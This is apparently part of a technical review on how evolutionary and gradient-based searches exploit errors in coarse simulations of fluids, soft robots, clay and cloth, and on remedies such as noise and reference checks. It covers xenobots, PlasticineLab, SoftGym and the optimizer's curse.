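Some features of the swimmers clearly suit the drag rule. Several of the fastest had a hollow body like a squid's mantle, but open at both ends. A squid needs one end closed so that squeezing the mantle shoots water backwards. Under per-face drag, squeezing out water produces no jet, so a closed front only adds resistance. Corucci and colleagues conclude that their model does not account for squid-like swimmers. The same kind of omission left Johnson and colleagues' jet-propelled swimmer motionless in a drag model.

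The stiffest robots are the most likely to have exploited the simulator. Some of the best swimmers among them knocked parts of their own bodies together, which set off fast vibrations that produced thrust. They relied on collision code that Hiller and Lipson had not designed to calculate contact forces accurately. In real water, the liquid squeezed out between two closing surfaces would also cushion the impact. Nobody reports rerunning these robots with a shorter time step or in a moving fluid, so the exploit remains unconfirmed.

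Johnson and colleagues criticize this work for pairing a highly sophisticated body model with a relatively simplistic fluid model. The criticism is fair for swimming, because a more accurate body model can't correct a wrong thrust force, and a body made of many independent voxels gives a search more ways to exploit the drag rule. Corucci and colleagues largely agree, blaming the fluid model for how similar their swimmers look and limiting their conclusions to their simulated world.

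Modeling the body and fluid in equal detail helps only if it makes the forces that drive the robot more accurate. Johnson and colleagues used a coarse particle fluid and rigid-plate bodies, which were hardly more realistic overall. The material point method can represent body and fluid with the same kind of particles, but that doesn't guarantee accurate forces between them. Voxelyze has much the same weakness on land, where it combines a well-tested beam model with a crude model of the floor.

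### Silicone copies

In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019) built soft robots in 108 different shapes to measure the gap between simulation and reality. None of the 24 earlier studies they list involved building more than 16. Each robot fits in a block two voxels long, wide and high. Each of the eight positions can be empty, passive or active, which gives $3^8=6{,}561$ designs, few enough to simulate in 58 processor-hours.

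The real voxels are hollow silicone cubes that swell when pumped with air. Deflated cubes buckle in ways that are hard to simulate, so the researchers allowed the muscles only to expand. Excluding motions that the model handles badly is a simple protection against exploits.

They tested nine of the shapes on a surface dusted with cornstarch to reduce friction. The score was the distance travelled in any direction. The two designs with the highest simulated scores, each a flat plate of four voxels with a single limb, also travelled farthest in reality. If the real ranking had been random, the chance of this would have been one in 36.

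However, both robots moved the opposite way from their simulated versions. One pushed off with its limb in simulation, but the real robot used the limb to pull itself along.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Shape | 108 built |
| Movement | 9 tested |
| Two longest distances | The same 2 designs in simulation and reality |
| Direction of those 2 designs | Both reversed |

Kriegman and colleagues suspected that friction caused the errors in direction. They tried many friction settings, but no single setting gave the right direction for all nine robots. Dividing each voxel into 27 smaller ones did not help either, so coarse resolution was probably not the cause. Coulomb friction does not depend on contact area, but a soft foot can also stick to a surface with a force proportional to that area. In earlier experiments by another group, this kind of sticking determined which way a soft robot crawled.

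The reversal looks more like an ordinary model error than an exploit, because the mismatches were not limited to the two winners. A score that counts distance in any direction hides this error, even though it would make the robot useless for reaching a target.

An earlier silicone robot failed for more practical reasons. *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* used Voxelyze to find shape changes that would let a damaged robot move again. The physical robot could change shape as planned, but it couldn't travel before or after the damage. Kriegman and colleagues explain that it was heavy, its feet had high friction, and the muscles on both sides all expanded at once, so it only pulsed in place.

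*Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (2022) used a simplified finite-element simulation instead of voxels to optimize bodies and gaits together. The simulation divides the body into small connected pieces. In the real world, the resulting robots beat one designed by an expert, but some designs performed worse than in simulation because of errors in the simulation.

### Living robots and a filter for noise

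In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used evolution to design xenobots, robots made of frog cells. Passive voxels stand for skin and active ones for heart muscle, which contracts by itself. The researchers suppressed the cilia, the tiny hairs that would otherwise make the organisms swim, so the robots move by pushing against the bottom of a dish.

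The researchers' first search produced powerful bounding gaits that they judged impossible to reproduce with living tissue. The real organisms sink and always keep part of their underside on the dish. The researchers therefore changed the simulation before searching again.

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Dry land | Water, with reduced gravity and drag on each outer face |
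| Muscle timing | Tuned by evolution | Random |
| Time in contact with the ground | 52.7% | 93.3% |

The researchers took the best design from each of 100 runs of evolution and tested it again with random changes to the muscle timing. They ranked the designs by their performance under this noise. A further filter rejected shapes with hollows that living tissue would close up, and bodies that were more than half muscle.

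They made six organisms from one design and tested their movement. In 27 trials of ten minutes each, the organisms moved in the predicted direction more consistently than chance would explain ($P<0.01$). Turning the design upside down significantly reduced the distance it travelled, both in simulation and in the dish. This is good evidence that the shape caused the movement, but it doesn't establish that the simulated speed was right.

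The experiment can't show how much the noise filter helped, because Kriegman and colleagues built none of the rejected designs for comparison and had also changed the simulated surroundings. They do cite earlier work in which resistance to noise predicted success in reality. The filter should remove designs that need perfectly timed muscles, but it is less useful against a constant error. If the simulator gives a certain foot too much grip, it does so in every noisy trial, so averaging the trials doesn't remove the error.

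Drag could cause the same problem. Some xenobot designs evolved a hole through the middle that reduced simulated drag, much as Corucci and colleagues' swimmers had. The researchers reproduced this shape in living tissue without muscle, so they couldn't test whether the hole helped the xenobot move.

### Soft tails in a tank

Soft swimmers have had fewer physical tests. In *Underwater Soft Robot Modeling and Control with Differentiable Simulation*, Du, Hughes and colleagues (2021) worked with a single robot called Starfish. They used gradients from their simulator to fit the model to the real robot and then to improve its movements. They ran the improved movements on the robot, added the new recordings to the data and repeated the process.

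This reduced the gap between simulation and reality and improved the real robot's performance. The improvement is more convincing because the controller used no feedback, so it could not correct its course when the model was wrong. Repeatedly collecting data near the current best movement also makes it harder for a search to keep exploiting the same error. But the result is for one body, so it doesn't show whether the model could be used to choose between bodies.

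In *Sim2Real for Soft Robotic Fish via Differentiable Simulation* (2021), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built three air-powered fish tails, each 10 centimetres long. They fixed each tail to a force sensor in a tank, so none swam freely. They used gradients only to find the stiffness of the silicone and the plastic spine, which took 22 minutes, compared with 214 minutes for an evolutionary method. They did not optimize a shape or a stroke.

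The simulation was fitted only to tails held still under constant pressure, but it predicted the flapping motion of all three tails with errors of at most 3% of the tail's length. Thrust was harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from the tail's motion and air pressure. When they trained the network on one tail's beats at 1 to 3 Hz and tested it at 4 Hz, it predicted nearly twice the measured force. They attribute the error to limited training data.

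These results support Johnson and colleagues' concern about unequal accuracy, since a model can predict a tail's shape almost perfectly and still get its thrust badly wrong. A search for maximum thrust with this network might well select fast beats because the network overestimates their force. Maloney and colleagues' robotic fish learned a rapid flutter in simulation, possibly for a similar reason.

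In 2026, Michelis et al. and Maloney et al. tested free-swimming robotic fish that agreed better with their models. But each team fitted its water model to the robot it was testing, and neither used the model to search for a new body.

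## Policies and gradients in particle fluids and simulated dough

Researchers often use simulations that represent material as particles to train robots to pour water, fold cloth or flatten dough. *SoftGym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides ten such tasks with rope, cloth and water, and *PlasticineLab* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) provides ten that involve shaping modelling clay. The material in these simulations moves when a tool pushes it, whereas a drag rule treats the water as still. Their errors come mostly from leaving out detail finer than a particle or grid cell and from how the program handles contact.

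### One time step in three methods

In smoothed-particle hydrodynamics, each particle stands for a small blob of fluid. The program first estimates the density around particle $i$ from its neighbours, then turns that density into a pressure:

$$\rho_i=\sum_j m_j\,W(|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j|),\qquad p_i=c^2(\rho_i-\rho_0).$$

Here $m_j$ is a neighbour's mass, $W$ is a weight that falls to zero at a fixed distance, $\rho_0$ is the fluid's normal density and $c$ is its speed of sound. The program pushes particles from high pressure towards low, adds viscosity and gravity, and then moves every particle a short way. The fluid has to compress slightly before it resists compression.

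SoftGym uses NVIDIA's FleX simulator, which is based on position-based dynamics, a method that corrects positions directly instead of calculating forces. The program moves each particle to where its current velocity would take it, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}\,\Delta t$. It then shifts the particles to satisfy a set of constraints, and divides each particle's total movement by $\Delta t$ to get its new velocity. For water, the constraint is constant density. For cloth, each particle should stay at a set distance from its eight neighbours, and other constraints resist bending. Satisfying one constraint can violate another, so the program repeats the corrections for a limited number of rounds. Any remaining error appears as stretching or compression.

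PlasticineLab uses the material point method, which has three stages:

1. **Particles to grid.** Each particle spreads its mass and momentum over the nearby grid points.
2. **Forces on the grid.** The program divides momentum by mass to get a velocity at each grid point, adds the effects of stress and gravity, and corrects the velocity wherever a tool or the floor is in the way.
3. **Grid to particles.** Each particle takes a weighted average of the velocities around it, moves, and updates its record of how far its material has deformed.

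A simulation of modelling clay also needs a rule that lets the clay keep its new shape. When the stress on a particle exceeds a limit called the yield stress, the program erases part of the recorded deformation, so the clay no longer springs back. PlasticineLab repeats all three stages 19 times for each action of the tool.

### Two blocks that touch too early

A one-dimensional example shows what the grid does to contact. Grid points lie 1 centimetre apart. The front particle of block A is at 0.6 cm and moves right at 1 m/s. The nearest particle of block B has the same mass and rests at 1.4 cm, so the gap is 8 millimetres. If each particle shares its mass between the two grid points on either side in proportion to closeness, both give 60% of their mass to the point at 1 cm. That point's velocity becomes

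$$v=\frac{0.6\times1+0.6\times0}{0.6+0.6}=0.5\ \text{m/s}.$$

The particles then average the velocities around them:

$$v_A=0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5=0.7\ \text{m/s},\qquad v_B=0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3\ \text{m/s}.$$

Block A has slowed and block B has started to move, although they are still most of a cell apart. Their total momentum is unchanged, but 42% of the kinetic energy is gone. PlasticineLab's particles also carry information about how velocity varies around them, which reduces such losses but doesn't prevent the early contact. Such programs usually spread each particle over more grid points than the example does, so the contact begins at a greater distance.

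The same arithmetic makes separate pieces stick. If A is at rest and B moves away at 1 m/s, B slows to 0.7 m/s and drags A along at 0.3 m/s. Each grid point has only one velocity, so the program treats neighbouring pieces as one continuous piece.

Material can also tear for no physical reason. In the example, two particles more than 2 centimetres apart never share a grid point, so they exert no force on each other. Between 1 and 2 centimetres, whether they interact depends on their position relative to the grid. Clay that starts with a particle every half centimetre could start to tear when stretched to twice its length, and would certainly tear at four times.

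### Squeezing, leaking and damping

*FluidLab* (Xian, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents ten tasks with liquids, ice cream and air. It simulates the liquids and ice cream with the material point method, and describes its liquids as weakly compressible. The simulated water has a stiffness of 277.78 and a density of 1, which gives a speed of sound of $c=\sqrt{277.78}\approx16.7$. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about 90 times slower than in real water. A paddle that suddenly starts moving at speed $v$ compresses the water in front of it by roughly a fraction $v/c$. At 1 m/s, this is 6% in the simulation and 0.07% in reality.

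A realistic speed of sound would need much shorter time steps. Sound in real water travels 15 centimetres during one of FluidLab's 0.1-millisecond substeps, which is more than nine cells if the 64-cell grid is a metre wide. Xian and colleagues checked that a body of liquid kept a steady volume for 10,000 steps. They use a separate, incompressible method for air.

Thin tools can let material through. The material point method applies contact at grid points, so a tool that lies between them may have no effect. A flat blade 3 millimetres thick, lined up with a 1-centimetre grid, misses every grid point in 70% of its possible positions. In the other two methods, a fast particle can jump from one side of a thin wall to the other in a single time step. In Johnson and colleagues' simulation, particles also escaped through the swimmer's plates.

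Position-based dynamics also slows down swinging objects. Suppose a particle circles a fixed point at the end of a rigid link and turns through an angle $\varphi$, in radians, in one time step. The program moves it in a straight line, then pulls it back onto the circle. Working through the next step gives

$$\tan\varphi_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sin\varphi}{2-\cos\varphi},\qquad \varphi_{\text{new}}\approx\varphi-\varphi^3.$$

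The particle loses a fraction $\varphi^2$ of its speed at every step, even though the model has no friction. At 2 m/s on a 40-centimetre link, with steps of 10 milliseconds, $\varphi$ is 0.05 and the particle loses about 7% of its speed in a quarter turn. Halving the time step roughly halves the loss.

A search could use any of these errors.

| Error | Possible false gain |
|---|---|
| Contact across a gap | Moving one piece of clay with another before they touch |
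| Pieces that stick | Carrying a second piece of clay by dragging the first |
| Tearing | Dividing clay by stretching it, without a blade |
| Compression | Fitting water into a cup that is too small |
| Leaking through thin tools | Getting a tool behind the clay without cutting it |
| Damping | Moving a full cup quickly without much sloshing |

These gains are hypothetical. The *SoftGym* and *PlasticineLab* papers describe no solution that relied on one.

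### Rope, cloth and water in SoftGym

In SoftGym, the search controls either a cup or "pickers", spheres with a radius of 5 centimetres that replace a robot's hand. When a picker closes near an object, the nearest particle attaches to the picker and follows it exactly. Lin and colleagues chose this design to separate planning from the difficulty of grasping. A picker can therefore lift a single point of a crumpled cloth, where a real gripper might slip or catch a second layer. Lin and colleagues also offer versions of the tasks with simulated robot arms.

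Six of the tasks are easier than the rest: carrying a cup of water, pouring it, straightening a rope, and spreading, folding or dropping a cloth. The program rescales each result $s$ as

$$\hat s=\frac{s-l}{u-l},$$

where $l$ is usually the result of doing nothing and $u$ is the best possible result. This scale would reveal some exploits. The spreading task, for example, rewards the area that the cloth covers as seen from above. If a search stretched the cloth beyond its real size, $\hat s$ would exceed 1.

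Other exploits would be harder to notice. In the dropping task, the pickers can't go near the floor, so they have to swing the cloth and let go to lay it flat. Numerical damping would change how far the cloth swings. The score for pouring depends on how much water ends up in the target cup, and the water in a cup is only 4 to 13 particles wide at the start, which leaves out small waves and thin streams.

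The best method was a planner that tried random sequences of actions in the simulator, kept the top 10% and sampled new ones near them. It used 21,000 simulated steps for each decision and solved most of the tasks. Reinforcement learning did well on several tasks when given a few well-chosen measurements, such as the positions of a cloth's corners. It did poorly on every task when given the positions of all the particles, and when it learned from images it scored far below the best possible on many tasks.

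Lin and colleagues treat the planner's score as an upper limit for methods with less information about the scene. But the planner is also the method best able to exploit FleX's errors, because it tests its plans in the same simulator that scores them. A learner given only images could score lower partly because it misses solutions that wouldn't work in reality.

### Clay in PlasticineLab

PlasticineLab's tasks include flattening dough with a rolling pin, winding a rope around a pillar and picking up a rope with chopsticks. The score measures how much the overlap between the clay and a target shape has improved. It is 0 for no improvement and 1 for a perfect match.

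PlasticineLab uses one-way coupling, so the tool moves the clay but the clay never slows the tool. The rolling pin can press with unlimited force, much as the joints of Ventrella's swimbots had unlimited strength. PlasticineLab does limit the tool's speed, mainly to keep the simulation stable. A plan could therefore score well in simulation but stall a real robot arm.

The program can also calculate gradients, so a planner can improve its actions by gradient descent. Huang and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods, trained for 10,000 attempts, with gradient-based planners that had 200. In ordinary contact, a grid point's velocity changes abruptly when a tool reaches it. For gradients only, they replaced this with a gradual change of strength

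$$s=\min\{e^{-\alpha d},1\},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the tool and $\alpha=666.7$. The contact strength falls to 37% at a distance of 0.0015 in the simulator's units and to 0.1% at about 0.01. They scored every finished plan with the ordinary, abrupt contact.

The table gives average scores over five versions of each task. The methods in the gradient columns use the same optimizer, Adam. The averages for the last five tasks come from the scores for individual versions.

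| Task | Best reinforcement learning method | Gradients, softened contact | Gradients, abrupt contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Move three blocks | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Press with a ring | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Wind a rope | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Write with a pen | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Pinch dents | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Roll dough | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Use chopsticks | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
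| Assemble two pieces | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Push a table leg | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Gradient-based planning with softened contact did best on nine of the ten tasks, but the comparison is uneven. The planner had full access to the simulation and produced one fixed sequence of actions, whereas reinforcement learning had to produce a controller that responds to observations. Huang and colleagues say their planner wasn't meant to find a controller for the real world.

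The closest thing to an exploit in their results is a fault in the scoring that would exist even with perfect physics. When the planner had to move three blocks to three targets, it often crowded two or three blocks into one target, because the score rewarded each particle for being near its closest target.

They also report giving the rope a yield stress of 200, instead of the usual 50, to stop it from fracturing. They don't say whether the weaker rope broke because of the grid or because clay that soft really would break.

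### Wrong gradients and wrong physics

Both sets of plans in the last two columns of the table were scored under the same abrupt contact, so the columns differ only in the gradients. Softening the contact made the gradients less faithful to the simulator but raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.60. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) explain why exact gradients can work so poorly.

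They compare two ways to estimate how a change would affect the average score over many slightly randomized trials. A first-order method calculates the exact gradient in each trial and averages the results. A zeroth-order method compares only the scores of the trials, as much of reinforcement learning does.

Suppose a robot finger scores 1 if it reaches a ball and 0 if it stops short. It aims 1 centimetre short, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so it succeeds in 16% of trials. Aiming slightly further would raise the average score at a rate of 0.24 per centimetre. But in each trial, a tiny change in the finger's position leaves the score unchanged, so every exact gradient is zero, and so is the first-order estimate, however many trials it uses. The zeroth-order method finds the right direction because trials in which the finger happens to go further score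 better.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp can still give unreliable gradient estimates. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a tenth of a millimetre, the gradient is 100 per centimetre on the ramp and zero elsewhere. Only about one trial in 400 lands on the ramp. A batch of 100 trials has a 78% chance of missing it entirely, and the estimate is then zero with no sign of uncertainty. If one trial lands on the ramp, the estimate is 1 per centimetre, about four times too high. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias" and show that it also affects simulators that smooth out friction.

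Stiff contact also makes first-order gradients less effective. In one of their tests, a block had to push another to a target, with a spring representing the contact. First-order gradients worked better than zeroth-order ones when the spring was soft (stiffness 10), but worse when it was stiff (stiffness 1,000). Chaotic motion, such as a double pendulum's, makes exact gradients unreliable over long periods. If a small difference grows by 10% at every step, it is almost 200 million times larger after 200 steps.

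In another test, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar as far from the pivot as possible. Exact first-order gradients kept moving the ball outwards until it missed the bar, and the optimizer couldn't recover. The zeroth-order method stopped at a safe distance because the ball had already missed in some of its trials. Suh and colleagues also combined the two estimates, relying on first-order gradients only where they roughly agreed with zeroth-order ones. The combined method avoided the worst failures and was slightly faster than the zeroth-order method in some tests.

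A bad design still gets a low score when the gradients are misleading. The ball that misses the bar scores low in the same simulator that supplied the gradients, so the failure is visible without a reference model. When the physics is wrong, however, the score itself is too high, and more accurate gradients would only help the optimizer reach the false gain sooner.

Softened contact can cause either problem, depending on where the program uses it. PlasticineLab uses it only for gradients, so it doesn't affect the final scores. FluidLab uses it in the simulation itself, so a tool affects liquid before touching it. That gives smoother gradients but also changes the physics that determines the score. Suh and colleagues suggest starting a search with smooth contact and gradually making it more realistic. The final plans would then have to work with the more realistic contact.

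Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *DaXBench*, found similar limits with simulated cloth, rope and water. If a controller never touches the cloth, the gradient is zero and can't be used to learn to reach for it. On a task that needs three folds, a gradient planner with a random start scored 0.14 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for a planner that only sampled. Refining the sampling planner's solution with gradients raised the score to 0.66. For pouring water, the sampling planner scored 0.58 with or without this refinement. Among learned controllers, gradient-based methods did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning at whipping a rope into position, a task where the score changes smoothly with the motion.

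### From simulation to real material

The tests on real robots are small, and none of them involves dough.

| Simulator | Main method | Test on a real robot | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftGym | Position-based dynamics | Two pick-and-place sequences with cloth | Cloth behaved similarly |
| PlasticineLab | Material point method | None | – |
| DaXBench | Material point method; springs for cloth | Straightening a rope in six pushes | Rope moved similarly |
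| FluidLab | Material point method | Latte art, ice cream, gathering floating objects, mixing | Tasks completed "to a reasonable extent" |

The researchers describe these results mainly in words and pictures rather than success rates, so it is unclear how often a plan would work or how much of its simulated score it would keep.

Lin and colleagues tested SoftGym's cloth model by running the same series of actions in simulation and on a robot. This did not test the search, and they still expect the direct transfer of learned controllers to be difficult. In the DaXBench test, a planner chose each push in simulation, and the robot observed the rope again before the next push. This feedback could correct moderate errors in the model, as feedback did for Maloney and colleagues' robotic fish.

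FluidLab's test is the most demanding of the three, because a real robot arm carried out motions optimized in simulation. Real frothed milk was stickier than simulated milk and tended to close up behind the pen that drew the pattern. The ice cream was hard to dispense at a steady speed, so its final shape differed slightly from the simulated one. Xian and colleagues blame inaccurate material models and properties, and suggest more particles and a finer simulation. They report no comparison with motions that the search hadn't selected, so these differences look like ordinary model errors rather than evidence of an exploit.

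Huang and colleagues propose fitting PlasticineLab's material properties to real measurements, which gradients make easier. The yield stress would matter most for gripping. When they varied it from 10 to 1,000 in a simple moving task, controllers trained with values above 100 usually performed about equally well. Below 100, the clay deformed so easily that it was hard to pick up without ruining its shape. The benchmark's usual value of 50 is in this sensitive range, so a controller could fail on real clay that is only a little softer.

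Newer work has focused on making gradients easier to compute and use. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several simulators that supply them on graphics processors, including MJX, a version of MuJoCo, and NVIDIA's Newton, which it uses for a robot-arm task. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) revisits Suh and colleagues' question with experiments that include tasks from another simulator, DFlex. Testing for exploits in simulated clay would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers could rerun the best plans and some ordinary ones on a finer grid, then try both sets on real clay and compare how much of its score each plan loses.

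## Why coarse models of continuous media are exposed to search

The table compares the main cases. A false gain is one that disappears in the reference model, and "never checked" means nobody seems to have reported running the selected design in a reference model.

| Case and working model | What the model left out | What the search found | Reference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers, Euler's method | Accurate time steps | Fast twitching of small parts | Repaired simulator | False |
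| Taylor and Massey's swimmers, sideways drag only | Lengthwise friction, moving water | Snake-like bodies | None | Never checked |
| Johnson and colleagues' triangle and jet, drag formula | Moving water | No search | Particle fluid | Model scored them too low |
| Maloney and colleagues' fish, MuJoCo ellipsoids | Wake | Small, fast flutter | None | Never checked |
| The same fish, tail beats capped at 4 Hz | Wake | Steering towards targets | Real fish in a pool | Partly holding |
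| Shim and Kim's flyers, strip forces | Disturbed air | Bird-like flapping | None | Never checked |
| Zheng and colleagues' hawkmoth, blade elements | Wake | A better stroke than the moth's | Navier–Stokes solver | Holding |
| Drela's Daedalus airfoil, boundary-layer code | Other lift values, missing from the score | A bump that cut drag by 13% | Same code, other lift values | Real only at the tested condition |
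| Cardoso and Marta's drone airfoils, fully turbulent flow | Laminar flow | Lower drag | Solver with transition | Often false |
| Goinis and colleagues' blades, RANS | Larger eddies | Lower pressure losses | Large-eddy simulation | Holding, but outflow angles broke their limits |
| Fazliani and colleagues' airfoil, NeuralFoil | Accuracy on unusual shapes | Lift-to-drag ratio of 360 | XFOIL | Probably holding, 9% lower |
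| Their car, learned model | Accuracy on unusual shapes | Drag coefficient of 0.065 | None | Never checked, not credible |
| Their blended-wing aircraft, learned model | Accuracy on unusual shapes | Less drag than theory allows | Induced-drag theory | False score |
| Verma and colleagues' fish, two-dimensional flow | Third dimension | Swimming in a leader's vortices | Three-dimensional flow | Holding, smaller gain |
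| Cheney and colleagues' voxel robots, long time steps | Prompt contact detection | Vibrating across the floor | Repaired simulator | False |
| Kriegman and colleagues' silicone robots, simple friction | Sticking to the floor (suspected) | Flat plates with one limb | Silicone copies | Top two held, direction reversed |
| Huang and colleagues' clay, material point method | Detail finer than a grid cell | High-scoring plans | None | Never checked |

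Two of the four false results came from numerical errors, one from treating all the air as turbulent, and one from a learned model. None came from a drag or strip formula, but researchers rarely checked designs optimized with those formulas, so this is weak evidence that the formulas are safe.

### Four possible explanations

One possible explanation is that drag formulas treat the water as if it never moves. If this were the main weakness, searches should keep finding motions that return to the same water. The robotic fish's flutter fits this prediction, but it remains untested. The missing wake can also make a model's scores too low, as it did for Johnson and colleagues' two swimmers. Ignoring the medium's motion clearly distorts scores, but the cases don't show that it raises more of them than it lowers. This explanation also doesn't cover the drone airfoils, because their solver did compute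 the air's motion.

The evidence is better that formulas fail when a search applies them to unfamiliar motions or shapes. The learned models made their worst predictions for unusual cars and aircraft. Several of the gains that held up came from searches that stayed close to known conditions. For example, Zheng and colleagues stayed within the moth's natural amplitude and frequency.

Models of other physical systems have the same weakness. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that relied on a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, yet put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected the model, the next search violated a different physical law.

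Repeating a small force error on every stroke does not make it proportionally larger, so accumulated error alone may not explain why search can exploit these models. A model that overstates thrust by 2% on every stroke still overstates it by 2% after 1,000 strokes. If drag grows with the square of speed, the swimmer's final speed is only about 1% too high.

The error matters much more when progress depends on a small difference between large opposing forces. Suppose a paddle's push supplies 100 units of momentum and its return takes away 95. Overstating the push by 2% raises the predicted net gain from 5 units to 7, 40% too high. Overstating the return by 6% instead reverses the predicted direction of travel. A crawling robot's progress can also depend on a small difference between forward and backward slipping, which might be why Kriegman and colleagues' robots went the wrong way.

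Energy errors can compound from one time step to the next, which helps explain Sims's twitching swimmers. But the drone airfoils had no repeated stroke, so compounding errors can't explain every case.

Finally, a search that can change the body has more ways to reach an error. Suppose a design has $n$ parameters, each between −1 and 1, and the model's error is

$$e=a\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i.$$

In a random design the contributions mostly cancel, and $e$ has a standard deviation of $a\sqrt{n/3}$. A search that pushed every parameter to its limit would reach $e=an$, which is $\sqrt{3n}$ standard deviations, or 2.4 for 2 parameters and 7.7 for 20. This is a worst case, because extreme parameters usually make the real design worse too. The drooping car may be close to this worst case, since 16 of its 20 parameters are near a limit.

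The number of parameters a search can adjust matters less than how strongly they affect the model's error. The robotic fish learned its flutter with a fixed body, while Lyu and colleagues adjusted 720 parameters of a wing without any obvious exploit. The cases best support the explanation that exploits arise from unfamiliar motions and shapes, which a search can reach more easily when it is free to change the body.

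### Why the winner's score is too high

Selection inflates the winning score even when a model has no bias towards any particular design. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for decisions in general. Let $d^*$ be the design with the highest score in the working model, and $d_R$ the design that is really best. Then

$$W(d^*)-R(d^*)\;\ge\;W(d^*)-R(d_R)\;\ge\;W(d_R)-R(d_R).$$

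The first step holds because no design is really better than $d_R$, and the second because no design has a higher working score than $d^*$. If the model's errors average zero for every design, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's average gap can't be negative and is normally positive. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof.

The effect is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Smith and Winkler found that, with 10 candidates, the winner's score is then too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 2.5 with 100 candidates, 3.2 with 1,000 and about 4.1 with 30,000, the number of tests in one of Sims's longer runs. If the standard deviation is 2%, the best of 1,000 candidates would score about 6.5%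 too high on average.

Real differences between candidates reduce the effect. With three equally good candidates, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) attribute the original paper's lower figures for the last two cases, 0.22 and 0.05, to an error in their simulation.

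Errors in physical models break these assumptions. Similar designs tend to have similar errors, so 30,000 related creatures amount to far fewer independent candidates. If every design has the same error, selection adds nothing to it. Both effects make the curse weaker than the simple calculation suggests. But a search also uses earlier scores to choose new designs, so it can follow an error that grows steadily in one direction, which random sampling cannot do.

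Errors also vary in size. Suppose 900 familiar designs have a typical error of 1%, 100 unusual ones a typical error of 5%, and all 1,000 are equally good. The best score among the familiar designs will be about 3% too high, and the best among the unusual ones about 12.5% too high. The winner will almost always be one of the unusual designs, although they make up only a tenth of the candidates. This may be partly why searches leave the range in which their formulas work.

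Some errors are rare but enormous. If one random candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault like the one in Sims's integrator, a sample of 10 has a 1% chance of including one, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a sample of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. An average error measured on a few dozen ordinary designs would probably not reveal the fault.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate of the design's value. For example, if the true gains of designs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5%, and the model's errors have the same standard deviation, a predicted gain of 20% should count as only 10%. Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know which probabilities to use. For a flow model, engineers could estimate them by running both ordinary and unusual designs in the reference.

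### Evidence against a special weakness

Some coarse models identified the best candidates despite their errors, as in the hawkmoth and silicone-robot cases. A more detailed model also does not always have fewer relevant errors. For example, ADflow solves fuller equations than XFOIL, but at the time only XFOIL could account for laminar flow.

Searches also exploit models that contain no fluid or soft material. Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Evolution quickly found near-perfect solutions by creating forces too large for the program to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the program calculated no strain on the aircraft or its pilot. In the video game *NERO*, evolved robots learned to walk up vertical walls by wiggling, which worked because of a bug in the game engine.

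We can't tell from these stories whether exploits are more common in models of continuous media, because Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and nobody counted the searches that went normally.

Coarse fluid models differ from other models most clearly in how hard their exploits are to check. Rerunning a simulation with a shorter time step will often reveal an integration error, but checking a swimming stroke found under a drag formula takes a physical experiment or a flow solver. Exploits of coarse fluid models are therefore more likely to go unnoticed, even if these models are no easier to exploit than others.

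### General remedies

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed the "minimal simulation". The designer roughly models a small set of interactions that is sufficient for the desired behaviour. Everything else in the simulation varies randomly from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on it cannot score well consistently. The modelled interactions also vary slightly, which favours controllers that tolerate modelling errors.

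The variation has to occur between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues had added the same excessive noise to every trial, and some controllers evolved to use it. These controllers scored well in simulation but failed on the real robot.

In one of Jakobi's tasks, a small wheeled robot had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light was on, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation used two straight corridors in place of the junction. Partway through each trial, it moved the robot from the first corridor to the middle of the second, facing a wall. A real junction has an opening behind the robot at that point, but the simulation had a wall there. Jakobi therefore varied how the robot's sensors responded to that part of the wall from trial to trial, so successful controllers had to ignore it. The program had only about 300 lines of code, but the evolved controllers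 worked very reliably on the real robot.

The same method could be tried on Maloney and colleagues' fish. Their recordings covered tail beats of up to 4 Hz, so the simulator could use a different thrust formula above 4 Hz in each trial, sometimes giving almost no thrust. A controller that relied on faster beats would then score poorly in many trials. But the designer has to recognize every unreliable part of the model, and Jakobi warns that some are hard to spot. Too much variation can also prevent any successful controller from evolving. The fish also can't learn to use the wake if the model omits it.

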